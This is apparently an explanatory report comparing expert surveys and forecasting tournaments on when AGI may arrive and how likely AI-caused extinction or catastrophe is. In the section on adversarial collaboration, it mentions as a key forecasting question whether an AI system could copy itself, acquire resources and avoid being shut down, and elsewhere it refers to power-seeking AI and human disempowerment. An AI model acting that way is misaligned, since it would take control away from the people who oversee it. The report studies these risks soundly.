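| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Machines could do over 90% of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply | Over 50% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 | One system passes a set of tests, including robotics | Over 50% |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | 103 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | No probability; 66% of respondents expect it by 2031 |

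### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, isn't in the table because its main milestones concern AI development. An AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely entirely on AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

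The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research quickly leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In December 2025 it published a model that moved its dates later, to May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) writes in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the new forecast is about four years later than the old one, and that the new model accounts for physical limits such as shortages of power and chips and delays in building data centres.

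The forecasts then started to move earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had been late 2029, sooner than the model's central date. By April 2026 he had moved his median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The model originally extrapolated METR's task lengths until they reached the level of an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to replacing every engineer, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend will accelerate as more computing power and better algorithms go into AI, which can change the forecast date enormously.

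The forecasters now prefer to use "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a regular interval. If that interval is D years, current uplift is u and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is:

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Suppose that engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and that an automated coder would make them five times as fast. The speed added by AI would have to rise from 0.5 to 4 times their unaided speed, which takes three doublings. If each doubling took eight months, the automated coder would arrive in two years. The result depends heavily on the current speedup, which is hard to measure. If engineers now work only 1.25 times as fast, the wait would be eight months longer.

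The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), relies on an estimate of this sort. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

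That is a big change to base on one estimate for one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters published in a hurry and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors. A superhuman AI researcher also wouldn't count as AGI by most of the definitions in the table. It would lead to AGI well before 2036 only if automated research solved the remaining problems, such as robotics, within a few years.

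The group's uncertainty about what comes later has been much greater than its headline dates suggest. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165.

### The older estimates for 2036

Before these surveys and models, the main estimates for 2036 were three from people at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's 10% in 2016 was a considered judgment made without a formal model. Davidson's central estimate of about 8% came from treating past AI research as a series of failed trials.

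In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of around 2050. She started from an estimate that the human brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, then estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine that could do what people do. One of her lowest anchors was the computation in a brain during childhood and youth, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the neural computation in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She based several anchors in between on how much training neural networks need as they get larger. She gave each anchor a weight, then forecast when someone could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and rising budgets.

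In 2021, Karnofsky drew on both reports and the ESPAI results to estimate a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

Two years later, in 2022, Cotra revised her estimate to a 35% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to start the transformation. The 35% figure is about the same as what the 2024 ESPAI round implies for 2036, although transformative AI and HLMI are different milestones.

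Davidson's simplest model, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, originally gave a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. After six more years without AGI, it would give 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, as of the end of 2026, with ten years left. In this version, a year without AGI counts as the same failure whether AI learned to write most software that year or made no progress. Davidson designed the method to leave out detailed evidence about the state of AI so that people could use the result as a starting point and adjust it. That was reasonable in 2020, but forecasters now argue mostly about the evidence it leaves out.

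Not every current estimate is higher than the old ones. LEAP's 10–15% would have looked ordinary beside them.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The definition of AGI can change forecasts considerably. The two Metaculus medians are about four years apart, with the later date for the harder question. Several of the safety leaders said they would have given earlier dates if the question had left out physical work, and one put the difference at one to three years. But these leaders expect rapid progress, and including physical work could delay the date much more for someone who thinks robotics will take decades.

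But different definitions probably don't explain the gap between LEAP and ESPAI. Unlike HLMI, LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills and can cost more than a human worker. It is much easier to reach in these respects, yet LEAP's experts give it a 10–15% chance by 2036, while ESPAI's researchers give HLMI 30–40%. LEAP does require a commercial product that beats 90th-percentile professionals, and then a majority vote, which may take a few years. These requirements seem unlikely to outweigh all the ways in which HLMI is harder.

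Definitions are even less likely to explain the gap between the safety leaders and ESPAI's researchers. The leaders' question closely resembles ESPAI's on full automation of labor, except that it covers more than 90% of jobs instead of all of them. The leaders' median date is 2033, and ESPAI's is 2098. The definitions could account for this gap only if automating the last tenth of jobs took 65 years. ESPAI's wording probably explains some of the gap, because random subsets of the same researchers gave about a 30% chance of HLMI by 2036 and just under 10% for full automation of labor. Most of the rest must come from differences in what the two groups believe.

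People given the same question also disagree widely. In the XPT, the median expert gave AGI more than twice the probability by 2050 that the median superforecaster did. When researchers kept Cotra's model and her estimates of the computation required, but used the superforecasters' expectations for the growth of affordable computation, the chance of having enough by 2050 was about 20%, compared with her roughly 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

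Part of that disagreement is about what current progress means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares Lifland with Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects HLMI much later. Forecasters like them can expect similar benchmark gains but different HLMI dates, because those who expect a later date may doubt that benchmark scores track progress towards HLMI. If so, rising scores won't settle the dispute, and it may continue until AI either takes over whole jobs or clearly fails to.

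Forecasters also disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees generally accepted that AI might improve itself recursively, but university researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that this would cause explosive growth. A forecaster who expects explosive growth can put AGI within a few years of the first automated researcher, whereas one who doesn't has to allow time for advances in areas such as robotics to come at their usual pace.

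LEAP's early waves showed no such division by profession. Out of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. Both findings can be right, because only about a quarter of LEAP's industry members work at the five leading companies, and the comparisons covered many subjects besides explosive growth. The 25 interviews are too few to show how large the division is. It is therefore still unclear whether the people building the most advanced systems expect AGI earlier than other specialists, and ESPAI's sample includes too few of them to settle the question.

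## How likely do AI researchers think extinction is, and who answers?

In ESPAI's surveys, the median AI researcher gives AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. The commonly cited 5% comes from the 2016 to 2023 rounds, and the median answer to the general question in the 2024 round was 10%. People who work on AI safety give much higher figures, and some critics suspect that people with similar worries are overrepresented among ESPAI's respondents.

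### Where the five percent comes from

The 2016 figure was the median answer for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI. AI Impacts added two questions about extinction or severe disempowerment in 2022 and a third in 2023. Its medians are below. A dash means the question wasn't asked in that round.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 5% | 5% |
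| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | – | 5% | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | – | 10% | 10% |
| The same as the general question, within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

The 10% is strange because it is higher than the 5% for the general question, which includes loss of control. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affects the answers. A different survey might have led people to cite a different number. Baobao Zhang and colleagues got 2% on a question that AI Impacts describes as similar but not identical.

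In the December 2024 round, the median on the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, and their mean was 18.2%. Of them, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Opinion moved much less than the median, which doubled. The mean on the same question rose by only about an eighth from 16.2% in 2023. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from one round number to the next. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, already gave at least 10%. On the general question, that share must have been between 38% and about half, because the median was 5%, so a modest shift was enough to push it past half.

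These answers don't come mainly from pessimists. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48). Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

### Why the mean is nearly twice the median

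The commentator Richard Hanania reads the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had given the highest answer possible for their quarter (1%, 10% and 25%), they would have contributed only (1 + 10 + 25) / 4, or 9 points, to the mean. The mean was about 18%, so the most worried quarter must have contributed at least half of it. By the same reasoning, that quarter's average answer was between 37% and 62%.

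The skew was larger in 2023, when the mean was more than three times the median. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of that year's answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean is better for someone who has no idea which researchers are right and wants to weight them equally, because it reflects the possibility that the worried quarter is correct. Respondents disagree widely about the size of the risk, and Hanania concludes from this that the field "can't agree on anything". But at least three quarters of them put the risk at 1% or more, so few regard it as negligible.

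### How much of it is extinction?

AI Impacts asks about disempowerment as well as extinction because it is interested in any future that would effectively be the end of humanity. As a result, nobody knows how respondents divide their 5% or 10% between the two. Katja Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about something other than extinction. She also suspects that "extinction" and "disempowerment" bring different causes to mind, so a report that mentions only extinction can mislead readers about both what respondents fear and how much they fear it.

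"Disempowerment" is hard to define, so two people who expect the same future could give very different probabilities for it. The 59 AI safety leaders who gave dates for AGI in February 2026 also estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and several explained how they had read the phrase. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive.

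### Safety specialists and the numbers in the news

The safety leaders' median was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%. Their lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median in ESPAI a little over two years earlier. Their question stopped at 2100, whereas ESPAI's general question has no end date, so the deadline should have made their figures lower.

They may know more about the subject than most AI researchers do, but people who worry about AI are more likely to join this group, as are people who expect AGI soon. Self-selection can also produce high estimates among people without special expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event began, their mean answer to an adapted version of ESPAI's general question was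 50.5%, higher than the safety leaders' mean and three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Some of the gap may come from small changes to the question, answer options that were ranges instead of exact numbers, and two more years of AI progress. But people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of the public or of AI researchers.

In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton estimated the chance of extinction within a decade. Hubinger put it at more than 10%, which was his personal view and not Anthropic's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He said the risk from today's models was low, but he worried about superintelligence, which he said researchers don't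 yet have a plan to align. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying "nobody knows how to estimate it".

The deadline attached to an estimate can change when the estimate is repeated. The main text of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade", but the summary above it gives "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

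Estimates quoted in the news wouldn't show what AI researchers think even if everyone quoted had answered the same question. A survey picks people from a defined population by a set rule, so we know how many gave a different answer or didn't respond. Reporters look for people who have already said something striking. In the 2024 ESPAI round, about 390 of 1,489 respondents (26%) gave a probability of at least 25%. That is enough for a newspaper to print an alarming estimate from a different published AI researcher every day for a year. It could do nearly the same with researchers who gave 1% or less.

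Lists of percentages also leave out anyone who doesn't state one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That warning can't be ranked against Geoffrey Irving's 50%. Sceptics are probably more likely to be left out, because many of them reject the exercise. Two of them raise objections that don't translate naturally into a percentage. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the prediction is too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, explains why designing a lethal virus is far from being able to make one.

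The 10% estimates from Hubinger, Hinton and the 2024 median should also not be treated as independent. Hinton was discussing the figure in the same week that Hubinger's statement was in the news. When Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 language models, their median answer was also 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar authorities. Once a number is well known, it becomes the natural answer, so further repetitions add little evidence.

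### Do worried researchers answer more often?

ESPAI surveys a defined population of researchers, but most of them don't reply. If worried researchers are more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey, its risk figures will be too high. This is the most serious of several complaints about bias, some of which appeared in Scientific American after the 2023 survey.

One complaint is that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which belong to or support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI safety, says some people in AI are uncomfortable with its influence. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that money for this sort of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the funding goes to paying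 respondents to reduce bias.

A funder could influence the survey only through its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take it after reading the questions, because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He particularly disliked having to assume that HLMI will be built. But the 2023 median was also 5% on the question about extinction or disempowerment, which doesn't require that assumption, so the assumption doesn't seem to produce the figure.

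Few sceptics could have started the 2023 survey and left when they saw where it was going, because 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Grace works through the worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least worried of all and the next least worried 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

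Roughly 85% of the people invited in 2023 never answered a question. The invitation didn't mention risk, but the third page of the survey mentions extinction, and people can read that far before they have to answer anything. About 15% of those who look at these pages leave without answering. Dietterich's refusal shows that some researchers stay away because of the content, but others have more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that recruiting people this way favours junior researchers and those who are keen to be heard.

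AI Impacts' best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest. Professional AI safety researchers would almost certainly choose that answer, so they can't be more than about a tenth of the sample. Grace also looked at only the people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate was also 5%. People who had thought so little about the topic are unlikely to have joined a survey because they were anxious about it, so anxious volunteers can't explain the median.

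People who have hardly considered the question also give an answer of 5%. This helps answer the charge that the figure is biased, but makes it harder to present as expert judgment. Dietterich similarly says that most respondents probably aren't carrying out a careful risk analysis. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, which is some reassurance. But this could be because thinking about AI risk makes researchers more worried, or because those who have thought about it and dismissed it are less likely to answer the survey.

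### How large would the bias have to be?

Removing the most engaged respondents can't bring back missing sceptics, and no check on the people who answered can fully settle what the others think. It is possible, however, to work out how strong the selection would have to be. Let s be the share of respondents who give at least 10%, and suppose that researchers with that view are k times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share of the population is then:

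(s / k) / (s / k + 1 − s)

In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. If researchers who held this view were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share across the field would be about 34%, and the median estimate would fall below 10%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond.

The differences AI Impacts could measure are much smaller. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate in 2023 and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who were undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher risk estimates than others, so their underrepresentation lowers the result. Opinions about AI could affect participation more than gender or education does, but the invitation doesn't mention risk,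 so a ninefold difference is hard to believe and a twofold one is easier to imagine. Selection could therefore explain why the median is 10% instead of 5%, but probably not why so many researchers take the danger seriously.

These checks also use the 2023 answers, and the response rate was lower in 2024, so they support the older 5% more firmly than the newer 10%. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why, but only 12 people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests that a better test would be to offer some people far more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents hold different views.

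The choice of population would be a problem even if everyone replied. The organisers acknowledge that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Coxon says that these researchers are privately afraid, which would mean that ESPAI's figures are too low, but he was describing his own colleagues and has no survey to support the claim. Mitchell points out that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Many people in that field regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that are happening now. Including both groups might raise the median, lower it or leave it unchanged.

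### Why only three percent name it as their main concern

A larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to contradict this. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Critics of ESPAI could take this as proof that its respondents are unusual.

The survey had a 4% response rate, and Grace points out that its organisers also excluded about 20% of completed surveys and don't seem to have reported any effort to measure non-response bias. Still, its finding and ESPAI's could both be right. A researcher can think that extinction has a 10% chance of happening at some point and still be more concerned about fake videos, which are already here. People answering an open question also mention whatever is on their minds, whereas ESPAI's question is specifically about the probability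 of extinction.

ESPAI's own respondents show the same pattern. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. If respondents had been allowed only one main concern, very few might have picked the last one, even if their estimates of the probability of extinction were the same.

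Other surveys suggest that the form of the question matters a lot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts each picked the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years, from a list of 24. No more than 27% picked any one risk, and the ranking only partly matched the experts' ratings of severity. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity. Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about self-improving AI, and 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. The sample was small and the question vague, but both shares are far above 3%.

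The two findings are compatible, but there is some tension between them. Someone who firmly believed in a 10% chance of human extinction might be expected to name it first, since it would be a far greater danger than almost anything else on these lists. Some researchers may have had disempowerment in mind when they answered, or a danger centuries away, and some may feel they can do more about the nearer problems. Others probably gave a number because they were filling in a form, and don't believe it firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about.

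## Why do superforecasters give lower risks than AI specialists?

In the XPT, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. They also had months to persuade each other, and the organisers offered money for persuading well.

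### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The specialists included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams, exchanged arguments with other teams and revised their forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would produce estimates that both groups could accept.

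Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for accurate predictions. This works badly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. A forecaster who correctly predicted extinction also couldn't collect the prize. For questions that ran past 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave an estimate and also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would answer, and participants scored highest for predicting those answers most accurately. The organisers gave separate prizes for good written reasoning.

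The table shows median estimates for AI from Hadshar and from Rosenberg and colleagues. Here, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Outcome caused by AI | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
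| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The relative gap between superforecasters' and AI specialists' risk estimates narrows as the deadline gets later. This suggests that they disagree partly about how soon AI could become dangerous, as well as about whether it ever will.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to estimate the risk again, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. This reduced the ratio between the two medians from about nine to six. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of a little over two. Only about 20 specialists answered, so these ratios are rough, but they suggest that a later expected date for AGI explains only part of the gap, and that superforecasters expect a long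 delay between AGI and any extinction it causes.

The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% against 4%). When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

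### Months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format and their fellow forecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He found that many fellow participants took recent progress in AI for another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

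McCluskey also didn't notice anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI specialists, had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. A couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough to absorb them.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, could in principle show whose estimates to trust. In both groups, the people with the best scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of specialists by this measure gave a median 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI specialists as a whole. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events, this favours the low estimates. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from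 predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their high scores may only reflect familiarity with each other's views.

### The search for a crux

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

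The debate covered "existential catastrophe", which the organisers defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition leaves out permanent disempowerment, which ESPAI's question includes.

For eight weeks, participants wrote on a private forum and held video calls that paired one sceptic with one concerned participant. On each call, both had to summarize the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

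The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates didn't overlap.

The organisers had chosen people from opposite ends of the range, so the final gap, a factor of more than 160, doesn't measure how far apart superforecasters and specialists are in general. The sceptics had also already taken part in the XPT without becoming worried, so they were the least likely to change their minds in a second debate.

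The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates. They turned the best 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four of them about an hour each. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and what they would then think of the risk. The organisers could work out the remaining number, because a person's present estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones:

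P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe, given crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe, given no crux)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives a 20% chance to a crux (an event that would change their estimate). The estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. In each group, at least half of the participants had a question that was about as informative as this or more so, but the answer would still leave a sceptic's estimate of the risk far below 20%.

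One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments that AI is dangerous but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would be relieved if several more years passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

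Other popular topics, including near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, were weak cruxes because both sides could expect the same developments and draw different conclusions. The best questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, while the best questions for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about whether their own peers would change their minds were also highly informative for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though conformity could also explain it.

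The 5% result is less surprising than it looks, because people who are confident that a risk is tiny must also be confident that they will go on thinking so. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't also expect a 20% chance of soon believing 1%, since their present estimate would have to be at least 0.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that a large disagreement would already be smaller if a single question could be expected to settle it. The project therefore shows that neither side expects to change its estimate much by 2030, though a surprise could still change either estimate a great deal.

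### Where the two groups agreed

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, where "powerful" meant better than humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

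Most of the gap disappeared when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and counted the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being as well as extinction caused by AI. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Very few people can have a well-founded view of the year 3000, and many participants were modest about their long-range forecasts, but the answers show that the sceptics didn't assume that AI was harmless.

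Some of the disagreement comes from how hard it would be to kill everyone. Teams in the XPT pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand others belong to tribes with no outside contact. Even a hostile AI might have no reason to hunt them down, and survivors like these would be enough to prevent extinction as the XPT defined it. When the adversarial collaboration asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, about eight times their median for extinction, and the concerned group's rose to 32%. Isolated survivors therefore matter a lot to the sceptics' estimate of extinction, but the sceptics still thought mass death on that scale was far less likely than the concerned group did.

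Several sceptics disliked being described as unworried. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance.

### What the newer panels add

LEAP surveyed its panel of AI specialists, economists and policy researchers about catastrophe in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how quickly AI improves before 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

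| Progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP uses the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. Its experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, and roughly 30% if progress is slow.

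The LEAP experts' 2% for slow progress is almost the same as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% in 2022, and their 10% for rapid progress is close to the XPT AI specialists' 12%. A LEAP estimate with no assumption about progress would presumably fall in between, so LEAP's experts seem to see less danger than the XPT's AI specialists did, even after four more years of fast progress.

The institute's summary of the wave gives only the experts' medians for the catastrophe question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still see less danger of mass death. They don't see less danger of the smaller disasters in the same survey. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will block or restrict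 the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did in 2022, but they no longer do. In LEAP's spring survey, their median year for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, gives much higher percentages, but for a much milder disaster. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each AI risk they knew about, they divided 100% among five levels of harm, and the organisers averaged the results. With no new safety measures, the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. With "pragmatic" measures, the figures were 12%, 12% and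 11%.

The study counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The study's organisers acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. These answers can't be used to derive a probability of extinction, because the scale has no level above one million deaths.

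The risks can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10% if they always occurred together. The experts didn't estimate the combined chance, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

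A fairer comparison is with LEAP's question about smaller disasters, which has the same $100 billion threshold. Both LEAP groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031. This gives about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, similar to the Delphi study's largest risks. LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower, so the comparison is rough, but superforecasters don't seem to give unusually low estimates for disasters that have happened before in some form.

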